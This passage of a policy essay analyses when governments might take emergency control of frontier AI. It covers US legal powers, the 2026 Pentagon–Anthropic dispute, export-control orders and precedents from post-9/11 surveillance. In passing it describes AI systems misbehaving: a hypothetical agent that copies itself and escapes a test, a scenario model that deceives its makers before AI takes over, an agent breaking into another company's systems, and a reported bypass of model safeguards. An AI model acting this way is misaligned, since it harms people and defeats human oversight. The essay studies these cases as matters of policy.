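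Speaking for humanity also has dangers. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, a reply to Sears, ask who would decide what humanity needs. They fear that a "global security elite" would decide, and that existing hierarchies between countries would become stronger. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis, which they think leads to surveillance of the entire planet. Their warning applies to MAGIC and to Forethought's project. A body that claims to protect everyone can treat any opponent as a danger to the whole world, while a government that claims to protect only its own nation still faces foreign rivals who can resist it.

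### When exceptional measures would be right

Some critics of Wæver and his colleagues think that governments ought to securitize certain dangers, such as climate change, because normal politics is too slow. Floyd's *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* adapts conditions for doing so from the ethics of war. Securitization is permissible only if there is a just cause, which requires a real threat to survival and not merely a fear of one. The government must also have the right intention, and the good it expects to do must be in proportion to the harm. Exceptional measures must have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives, judged on the evidence available at the time.

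A duty to securitize also requires that officials have tried plausible, less harmful measures at least once and seen them fail, unless they already have enough evidence that the alternatives won't work. For example, a government under missile attack needn't try diplomacy before shooting the missiles down.

Floyd argues that a government is free to reject securitization even if it has the best chance of stopping a grave threat, because predictions about what will work are uncertain and leaving people a choice has moral value. Once the alternatives have failed, the evidence is strong enough to outweigh that value, and securitization is no longer optional. Trying the alternatives first may also reduce the threat, and it spares civil liberties that emergency measures often infringe. This argument is more convincing for slow threats than for fast ones, because many people could die if the first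 attempt fails.

Suppose an AI agent were disabling hospital systems across a country and copying itself to new machines. Officials who cut off its computing power could probably meet all of Floyd's conditions, and might well have a duty to act. If the same agent had escaped from a test and done no harm, they would find it much harder to argue for anything more than inspections or a short delay. An order to take over every frontier developer would be difficult to justify in either case, since most would have had nothing to do with the incident.

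These conditions cover only the decision to begin emergency measures, so a government could meet them all on the first day of a crisis and still keep its powers after the danger had passed. Outsiders also can't easily judge whether the conditions are met when the evidence is secret, as it often would be.

### Security as an argument against regulation

Officials and companies also use national security to argue for fewer rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance. The next month OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to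 overtake us by 2030". In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which supporters said was necessary to avoid losing to China.

Supporters of the moratorium on state AI laws made a securitizing move when they named an enemy and asked Congress to suspend the states' normal power to legislate. The move failed because Congress as a whole did not agree, and the moratorium never became law. Securitization theory therefore covers deregulation as well as control, since people argue for both by saying that the danger is too great for the usual rules.

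Abiri thinks the case for deregulation rests on three false assumptions. The first is that a lead gained by moving faster will last, but the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The second is that regulation greatly slows innovation, but clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. The third is that speed makes a country safer, but models without safeguards could help its enemies spread disinformation or make biological weapons. The first criticism is the strongest, though even a short lead may be worth more as AI improves faster. The evidence on innovation is thinner because much of the research concerns environmental rules and may not apply to AI.

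Deregulation can also make emergency control more likely. A federal ban on state AI laws would remove some of the few authorities able to act independently of Washington. It would also leave officials with fewer ordinary measures to try if a model caused a disaster. They could then say, perhaps truthfully, that exceptional measures were their best option. Floyd would answer that they should have put ordinary measures in place earlier, but that would be little help to a government already in a crisis.

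## Who would take control: government, military or a company

Officials who decide on exceptional measures still need legal authority to act and an office to carry out their orders. In a crisis, several parts of the US government could try to take charge of frontier AI, and a company might also gain power. Forecasters disagree about who would gain most, partly because they imagine different crises.

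### Forecasts since 2024

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected the US government to start a project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought officials would act once models became too capable to ignore, much as governments suddenly recognized the threat of COVID-19 in early 2020. The leading developers would join more or less voluntarily. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, the national security services would guard the weights, and Congress would pay for an enormous computing cluster. Aschenbrenner thought the government might arrange this by contract, much as it buys aircraft from Boeing.

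Anthropic's Mythos caused alarm in 2026, but the US government did not start the AI project that Aschenbrenner had predicted. It restricted who could use certain models and left the developers competing with one another. The deadline Aschenbrenner gave has not passed, so he could still be right.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, follows a fictional developer called OpenBrain. Chinese spies steal one of its models, and the US government tightens security at the company. A leaked memo later reveals that a newer model may be deceiving its makers, and officials join the company's executives on an oversight committee. In one ending, the committee keeps using the model, and AI eventually takes over and kills almost everyone. In the other, the committee restricts the model, and the president uses the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain most of its American rivals' compute.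 OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, and it builds an obedient superintelligence that the committee controls. Humanity survives, but a handful of executives and officials gain more power than any government has ever had.

The forecasters behind the scenario pushed their dates back after publishing it, then brought them forward again in 2026. In a November update, they all thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Plan A, their later recommendation, has no single winner.

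Other forecasters replied to Aschenbrenner that a single project was unlikely, because it would remove the competition that had put American developers ahead. They expected soft nationalization instead, in which the government would add one kind of influence at a time, such as resident inspectors, seats on boards or a requirement that it approve large training runs. It would take over a developer completely only as a last resort. Events have fitted this forecast better than Aschenbrenner's, but it is also easier to satisfy, since almost any new restriction counts in its favour.

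The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written after the June order against Anthropic, divides nationalization into stages. The government first demands information through model tests, incident reports and disclosure of large computing clusters. It then attaches conditions to releases and risky uses. Later it becomes part of the developers' operations through classified work and priority access to chips and power. Officials seriously consider seizure only if these measures disappoint them or a crisis occurs. Four events could speed up the process: a model crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, officials learn of a major training run too late, the armed forces come to depend on frontier models, or a rival country makes a breakthrough.

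A government takeover might also weaken the lab it was meant to control. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years doing technical work at a frontier developer, imagines how a contract dispute could escalate. In this scenario, the Pentagon obtains a model on its own terms, finds that it refuses some military requests, and forces the developer to retrain it. A few senior researchers leave and the rest stop working late. Investors become alarmed, and the developer can no longer pay for the compute it has ordered. The government rescues the developer in return for board seats and ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind the frontier.

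Automated research would weaken this protection. jhallard argues that a developer that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, but one with 15 executives in charge of automated research would be much more like an ordinary defence contractor. A government might therefore wreck a developer by trying to take it over today, but succeed if it waited until research was automated.

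| Forecast | Trigger | Who holds the weights | Who holds the compute | Who has release authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | Models capable enough to alarm Washington | A joint project under national security control | The same project | The government |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Theft of a model, then a leaked memo about deception | The leading developer, until AI takes over | The leading developer, until AI takes over | A committee of executives and officials, until AI takes over |
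| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The same events | The leading developer, under the committee | The leading developer, with most of its rivals' chips | The committee |
| Soft nationalization (2024) | Growing security worries, with no single event | Private developers | Private companies, which report to the government | Developers, subject to more and more government conditions |
| The Cairo Review (2026) | A dangerous capability, a hidden training run, military dependence or a foreign breakthrough | Private developers, with some models in secure government facilities | Cloud companies, with government priority | Disputed between developers, cloud companies and the government |
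| jhallard (2026) | A contract dispute, then a financial rescue | A developer with government appointees on its board | The developer, with government guarantees | The government, over a developer that has fallen behind |

Only Aschenbrenner expected the weights to leave private hands. In the other forecasts that end with humans in control, a developer keeps its models and officials gain power over what it does with them. The trigger can also be smaller than most of these forecasters imagined. According to The Cairo Review, public reports traced the June order to a warning from Amazon's cloud business about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, a problem Anthropic considered limited.

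### What American law allows

The Defense Production Act gives the president the broadest powers. Under Title I, the government can require a company to accept its contracts and fill its orders first, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. Other parts of the Act provide for loans and purchases and let the government demand information. President Biden used the information power in his 2023 order to obtain reports on AI training. Officials routinely require companies to put government orders first, but Rozenshtein notes that they have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so its limits are uncertain.

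The Act covers some parts of control over AI better than others. An order to sell the Pentagon access to an existing model would be close to how the Act is ordinarily used. If the Pentagon wanted the same model without the developer's usage rules, the developer could say it doesn't sell that product, and a court might agree with either side. An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend. Companies may normally refuse orders for things they don't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, and a developer could argue that forced retraining violates the First Amendment by making it express values it rejects. Developers could probably also object that they don't supply model weights if ordered to hand them over, since the leading developers don't sell them.

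The president's legal position is stronger for compute than for models, because the Act mentions facilities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a president who wants to control the civilian distribution of a material must first find that it is scarce and essential to national defence. AI chips would probably qualify, but model weights might not, because anyone who has them can easily copy them. The transfer of chips in *AI 2027* is therefore more legally plausible than a seizure of models.

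Most of the Act is temporary. It was due to lapse on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap spending bill extended it to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The bill became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A House bill would renew the Act for five years but confine Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. That might prevent a president from using Title I in a contract dispute, but after an AI-enabled attack the president could declare an emergency. A draft amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would do more to prevent lock-in by limiting certain controls on the civilian market to one year, plus up to 180 days if the president reported to Congress that national defence required the extra time.

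Export control law is narrower but faster. The Commerce Department can send a company a confidential "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the June letter covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the department later allowed release to selected partners. A licence requirement can therefore give officials something close to release authority. It can also cut off Americans. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic had to shut everyone out because it could not check its users' nationality at scale.

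It is doubtful that the law extends this far. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the authority for the June order plausible. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. Weights probably count as technology, so a developer that sends them abroad or shows them to a foreign employee is probably exporting them. But a customer who reads the model's answers never sees the weights. Commerce could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Under its rules, however, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from it. In May 2025 the Trump administration also rescinded a rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

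Export law gives the Commerce Department no general power over AI training inside the United States. The law could still slow a developer down, because many AI researchers are foreign nationals who would need a licence to work with the model's weights.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury enforces it through sanctions, some of which already cover cloud services. But the Act exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and it gives officials no obvious power over an American developer with American customers. The Supreme Court has struck down most of the tariffs that Trump imposed under it, so judges may read the Act narrowly.

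Supply-chain rules let the Pentagon exclude a company it considers a security risk from military work. They don't give it access to the company's model weights or a say over training. But a developer could lose customers as a result, which may be enough to make it agree to other demands. Rozenshtein points out that a threat under the Defense Production Act can work the same way, because the threat only has to be credible. He also notes that it is hard to call a company a supply-chain risk while claiming that the country cannot do without its technology.

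All four kinds of law make it much easier for officials to block a model than to run one. A government that wanted to direct frontier AI would need new legislation, a willing developer, or a developer too frightened to challenge it in court.

### The president's head start

A president could act before anyone else, because the departments that hold these powers all answer to the White House. The Commerce Department withdrew its order 18 days after Anthropic received the June letter, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. This suggests that the president's officials can lift a restriction as easily as they impose one.

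The White House may act quickly without having a plan. In May it withdrew an executive order on frontier models and then issued a slightly different version, which an article in The Cairo Review takes as a sign of disagreement inside the administration. The same article concludes that cloud companies, developers, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the June decision. In a worse crisis, much would depend on which official reached the president first.

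Presidents might also gain influence by making the government a shareholder. The government already owns part of the chip-maker Intel, and Wu (2026) notes in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* that Senator Sanders's bill for public stakes would cover chip manufacturers as well as AI developers. A shareholding might be harder to undo than an emergency order because it would not lapse when the emergency ended.

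### Soldiers and spies

The Pentagon buys AI models, and its main demand is that developers not limit how it uses them. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. Lawfare traces the Pentagon's confrontation with Anthropic to this policy, which clashed with the company's bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. If the Pentagon won such a dispute, it would get models to use inside its own secure systems, but not authority over their release.

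jhallard estimates that a model obtained in this way would fall behind the frontier within a quarter, and within a year might be worse than models that hobbyists can run. To stay ahead, the armed forces would need a continuing supply of new models, so they would depend on the developers or on other parts of the government. For example, only the Commerce Department can override a company's usual right to refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. The military is therefore unlikely to take lasting control of AI by legal means, though a coup would not depend on any of these laws.

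Intelligence agencies have less visible advantages. The National Security Agency (NSA) sets the criteria for early government access to new models. It also spies on foreign networks and protects American ones. In June it was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese systems. Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency to help.

The NSA has mixed motives. If a new model found a serious flaw in widely used software, the agency would have reason to warn the software's maker, but also reason to keep the flaw secret and exploit it. To delay a model's release, the agency still has to persuade the White House or the Commerce Department, which hold the legal powers to stop it. The NSA is therefore more likely to influence whoever takes control than to take control itself.

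### How a company could gain

A crisis could strengthen a company if officials closed down its rivals. jhallard thinks the government might choose a national champion, probably a cooperative developer that was behind the leaders, and send it chips, contracts and money. Its competitors might then give up or move abroad. The champion would become more powerful at home, but jhallard thinks it would improve more slowly without competition. *AI 2027* avoids this problem by having the president help the developer that is already ahead.

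A company could also gain power if the government came to depend on it. Suppose only one developer's model could find and repair flaws in the power grid fast enough during a cyberattack. Officials could compel the developer to supply that model, but they would struggle to make it build a better one and could not replace its researchers in time. The developer might then demand relief from regulation or a say in who else could release models. Cloud companies could make similar demands, since they own most of the compute. The Cairo Review calls them potential "quasi-regulators", because Amazon hosts Anthropic's models and also helped alert the government to the alleged problem with Fable 5.

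Who would use this power depends on who controls the company. Anthropic's control structure is set out in the documents it filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public, which Fortune described that month. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the votes, and the seven co-founders hold it through a company of their own. Their control ends if the number of co-founders in that company stays below three for 90 days. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they would keep their voting control after doing so.

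All the other shares together carry 49.9% of the votes on those matters. If the government acquired half of them, and votes were in proportion to shares, its part of the vote would be

0.5 × 49.9% ≈ 25%

A public stake of half the company would therefore still leave the founders with a majority of the votes. Congress could write different voting rights into the law that created the stake, but buying shares on the market would give the government little control.

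This arrangement protects Anthropic's leaders from investors who might want them to put profit first, and the trust provides some oversight of them. It protects them much less from the government. Officials who wanted to change how the company was run could focus on the trustees and the seven founders, and jhallard thinks governments are good at pressuring executives. The trust has no end date, but its powers can be amended, so a determined government might also press for an amendment.

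A company that still depended on the United States for data centres, customers and export licences would gain most by partnering with the government. Executives and officials could then use each other's power, and it might be hard to tell which of them was in charge.

### China's emergency framework

China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any disaster into four phases. Officials first try to prevent disasters and prepare for them, then watch for signs of one and warn people, then deal with the emergency itself, and finally oversee the recovery. In September 2025, a national standards committee applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines that cover ten categories of incident. Zhang and colleagues suggest what each phase might involve for frontier models. Developers would test for dangerous capabilities before an emergency and watch for suspicious requests. Once an emergency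 began, they would suspend or restrict the model responsible, and companies that supply compute could cut off a system that was copying itself.

These proposals leave much of the work to companies, but the state could direct those companies. In early 2026 Chinese technology companies and local governments rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. They could do this without taking over a developer because they could instruct many of the organisations that used it.

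The Cairo Review expects Beijing to continue in this way, because a formal takeover could drive away the engineers and entrepreneurs it needs. After a serious incident, officials would probably start with tighter licensing, guaranteed government access to models and control over who gets compute. Full nationalization would become more likely if a developer the state depended on resisted its instructions, or if there were a threat of war over Taiwan. It might also follow an American breakthrough or the discovery that Chinese developers were using foreign data centres to avoid supervision. The article finds no evidence that China's AI developers are deeply involved in its military industry, so civilian regulators and the Communist Party seem more likely to take control than the army.

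An AI crisis would probably change less in China than in the United States, because the Chinese state already controls releases. For the recovery phase, Zhang and colleagues propose investigations, better safety policies and regular drills, but no procedure for lifting the restrictions that officials impose during the emergency.

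## What the US government did about frontier AI in 2026

American officials used or threatened to use several of these powers in 2026. None of the incidents that prompted these actions killed anyone, so the year shows how consolidation can begin without a disaster, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen after one.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute began over a contract. Judge Rita Lin recounts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon had cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them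 but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's main objection was that a private company should have no veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a four-page memo that he feared Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the military would depend on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company. He later added that Anthropic had wanted officials to call it whenever they needed an exception to its bans.

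Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. The Pentagon's supporters think such doubts are reason enough to avoid a supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that commanders cannot be sure what they can rely on if a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

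On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened otherwise to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it. Agencies including the State Department began cutting off Claude within days. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. Anthropic received the notice a day later and saw the supporting documents only after it had sued.

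### Two courts and two laws

Lin blocked most of these measures in March and struck them down on 27 August. PBS News' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reported that her March ruling led the administration to remove its risk labels and let officials and contractors keep using Claude. In August she found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand.

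Lin also found that section 3252 of the military code, the law Hegseth had cited, did not apply to Anthropic. It covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access a model once the military had installed it. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin doubted that the government had ever feared sabotage, because on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Even so, she left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully, and rejected the company's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers.

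The other designation is still in force. Hegseth made it under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review it. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military supply during an active conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

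The 2018 law is broader than section 3252. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that it covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic has no remote off-switch, but it trains each new version of Claude, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer had warned that Anthropic might announce new red lines, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

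The majority disagreed with Lin about free speech, concluding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI. It also held that the government could act first and hear Anthropic's side later. The majority considered any mistake over notice harmless because the Pentagon had sent its supporting material on 19 March and denied Anthropic's request for reconsideration on 3 June.

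Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", show that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive interference, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. In October, Anthropic raised a similar objection when it asked the full court to rehear the case (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). CCIA, an industry group, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

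Anthropic's victory in August ended the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, but the Pentagon may still exclude Claude from its own supply chain. On 20 November, when the full court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. Morse notes that since 2018 the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases.

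If it stands, the September ruling will matter more in an AI crisis than the August one. After an attack, officials could plausibly claim that they had no time to hear a company's side before acting, and judges would probably be at least as reluctant to overrule them as they were in April. But the 2018 law concerns what the government buys, so it doesn't let officials stop a model's release or take its weights.

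### From a request to an order

According to Transformer, the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to its Mythos model any further. Officials apparently feared that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve more customers as well as the government. They had no specific legal authority to block a release. Anthropic could have refused, but its relationship with the government was already poor. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

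Executive Order 14409 set up a more regular process for this kind of oversight. Trump had planned to sign a similar order on 21 May but decided not to because he thought it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). He signed the new version on 2 June. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

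The administration said the order was meant to strengthen cyber defences without burdening innovation. The order, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also sets up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can coordinate repairs to software flaws. Its section on frontier models states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or advance approval. But companies cannot sue to enforce the order, and agencies keep any powers they already have under other laws. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form while building "significant institutional architecture" for reviewing models.

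Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers to order Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more restricted version that the company had released widely that week. Anthropic took both offline for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the directive did not specify the national security concern. If Amazon's reported warning about Fable 5's safeguards was right, officials had a reason to act before the problem spread and to avoid describing it in public. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding.

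Anthropic did not deny that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence, and argued that the directive met none of these standards. Its procedural objection is convincing even if officials were right about the danger, because a company can't fix a problem, or show that it doesn't exist, without knowing what it is. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises other developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

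The Commerce Department first allowed Anthropic to release the models to selected partners, then withdrew the controls on 30 June. Leicht credits Fable 5's classifiers for officials' acceptance of its release, and they were probably central to the settlement. Export law did not change, and no court ruled on whether the directive was lawful before the department withdrew it, so the department could send a similar letter about another model at any time.

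### A real breach and a request about codes

The OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face in July was more serious than a reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, because the agent had already entered another company's systems. Yet the US government's strongest response to that summer's safety failures was September's voluntary accord. How strongly a government responds may depend less on the harm than on which office learns of it first and what powers that office has.

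The White House then declined to publish its guidance on frontier AI. Secrecy has some advantages, since developers could tune a model to score just below a published threshold, and foreign governments could learn from it which abilities worry American officials most. But if outsiders can't read the rules, they can't tell whether officials treat Anthropic and OpenAI alike, and a developer that has fallen out with the administration has little way to show that it is being singled out.

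In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. The agency wanted only a small team to continue, working with NSA staff. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found. The agency has mixed motives about weaknesses in cryptography, as it does about those in software, because it might want them repaired or might want to be among the few who know of them.

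On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic replied in a joint statement that announced no pause. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. The joint statement suggests that developers don't automatically do whatever an agency asks. But the companies could have agreed to some of the request in private, and they had restricted the findings much as a cautious agency would want.

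### Reversal or permission

| Step | Trigger | Legal basis | Notice | How long it lasted | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act, 24 February | Anthropic's refusal to accept "all lawful uses" | Defense Production Act, threatened only | Three days | Until the Pentagon chose exclusion instead | The power to threaten it again |
| Government-wide ban, contractor boycott and section 3252 designation, 27 February to 3 March | The same refusal | Presidential directive, Hegseth's directive and section 3252 | Public posts first, then a letter | Less than a month before Lin blocked them | A judgment against the government, open to appeal |
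| Designation under the 2018 law, 3 March | The same refusal | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Letter on 4 March, with reasons on 19 March | Still in force in early December | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Request to limit access to Mythos, spring | Hacking ability and scarce compute | None specific to releases | Informal request | No public end date | A precedent for informal requests |
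| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Concern about advanced AI and cybersecurity | Presidential authority, with voluntary participation | Published text, but classified tests | Still in force in early December | Early government access and a role in choosing partners |
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Reported way round Fable 5's safeguards | Export controls | Same day, without specific reasons | 18 days | The power to send another letter |
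| Response to the Hugging Face breach, from July | Break-in by an OpenAI agent | No binding measure | Guidance not published | Nothing binding to lift | A voluntary accord and unpublished guidance |
| NSA request on cryptography, reported in December | Weaknesses found by the companies | None reported | Request to two companies | Not settled by 5 December | Restricted access to the findings |

People who expect emergency control to fade can point to the June directive, which officials withdrew after 18 days. Trump pulled back from the May version of his executive order, and a judge ended the government-wide ban on Anthropic. On this reading, the government overreached, found that its measures were costly or unlawful, and mostly backed down. The designation under the 2018 law is an exception, because it has lasted more than nine months and survived a court challenge.

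Leicht thinks the lasting change was that developers got into the habit of asking the government first. The delay to OpenAI's 5.6 models fits this view, as does the two companies' decision to take their cryptographic findings to officials. If Leicht is right, the directive's withdrawal is weak evidence that its effect has ended, because an order that has frightened every developer can still influence them after it is withdrawn.

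The two readings are compatible, since an order can keep developers cautious after officials withdraw it. It is hard to know how much of the caution came from the government. Anthropic was already holding back Mythos because of its hacking abilities when the White House asked the company not to widen access, and some developers want early government tests because they are worried about their own models. A developer may also tell officials about a release without accepting that they can forbid it.

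Cases where officials objected to a release would best show whether consultation is voluntary. If a developer went ahead and the government didn't retaliate through contracts or export licences, consultation would look voluntary. If developers repeatedly waited longer than 30 days, or withdrew features after an unwritten request, the government would have something close to a veto. A year without public conflict would prove little, because companies might already be doing what officials want without being ordered to.

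Researchers would also need to compare delays before and after June 2026, and separate the time a developer spent on its own safety tests from the time it spent waiting for officials. They could check whether companies that skipped the voluntary review fared worse than those that took part. If the next president's officials stopped asking for delays, researchers could also see whether developers still waited for approval out of habit.

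Several bills in Congress, including the AI Kill Switch Act, would write some emergency powers into law. Congress could collect this evidence without a new regulator by asking each developer when a model was ready, when officials first saw it, what the officials requested and when customers got access. Developers could publish most of those dates without revealing how their models work.

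## What became of the surveillance powers adopted after 9/11

The American measures against AI companies in 2026 are too recent to show whether emergency control lasts for years, but the surveillance powers that the US government took after the attacks of 11 September 2001 have a 25-year record. Congress made some of them permanent, narrowed others and let two of the most contested expire, though the government still collects information under one of those two.

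### The Patriot Act and Stellar Wind

The USA PATRIOT Act gave investigators wider powers to tap phones, search property and demand records. According to ProPublica's timeline, the House debated the final version for one hour and passed it by 357 votes to 66, and the Senate passed it by 98 to 1. President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks. As a safeguard, Congress set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005.

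Support had fallen by the time Congress renewed the Act in March 2006. According to the Department of Justice's *Passed by Congress*, the yes vote in the House fell from 83% in 2001 to 58% in 2006, and from 69% to 22% among House Democrats. But the renewal made 14 of the 16 expiring provisions permanent. The expiry date had given opponents one good chance to remove these powers, which would have lapsed without renewal, but opponents were still a minority. After the renewal, they would have to pass a new law to remove them.

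In October 2001 Bush secretly authorised the largest new programme, code-named Stellar Wind. Most members of Congress did not know about it. The NSA could collect the contents of some international calls and emails without a warrant, and could collect metadata (records of who contacted whom and when) in bulk. The *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014), by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism measures, describes how the programme continued. Each authorisation ran for a limited number of days, but the president renewed it every 30 to 60 days until 2007, each time finding that an extraordinary emergency still existed.

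At that pace Bush must have renewed the programme at least 30 times. The short deadlines did not restrain it, because the official who wanted the power also decided whether the emergency had ended. The board quotes a 2009 conclusion by the inspectors general of five agencies that the programme had become "more a permanent surveillance tool". They also found that it had received too little legal review at the start, according to a press account on the website of the Office of Speaker Emerita Pelosi.

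In 2003 Justice Department lawyers began to reassess the programme and came to doubt that parts of it were legal. In March 2004 Bush stopped the bulk collection of internet metadata, but four months later a judge allowed it again under a law meant for devices that record dialled numbers. The lawyers' objections changed the legal basis for the collection and added some restrictions, but interrupted it only briefly.

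### The secret reading of Section 215

In December 2005 *The New York Times* revealed that the NSA was intercepting international communications. Phone companies were also giving the agency their customers' calling records, and they grew uneasy about it while *USA Today* investigated. The government therefore sought a court order that would compel them to provide the records.

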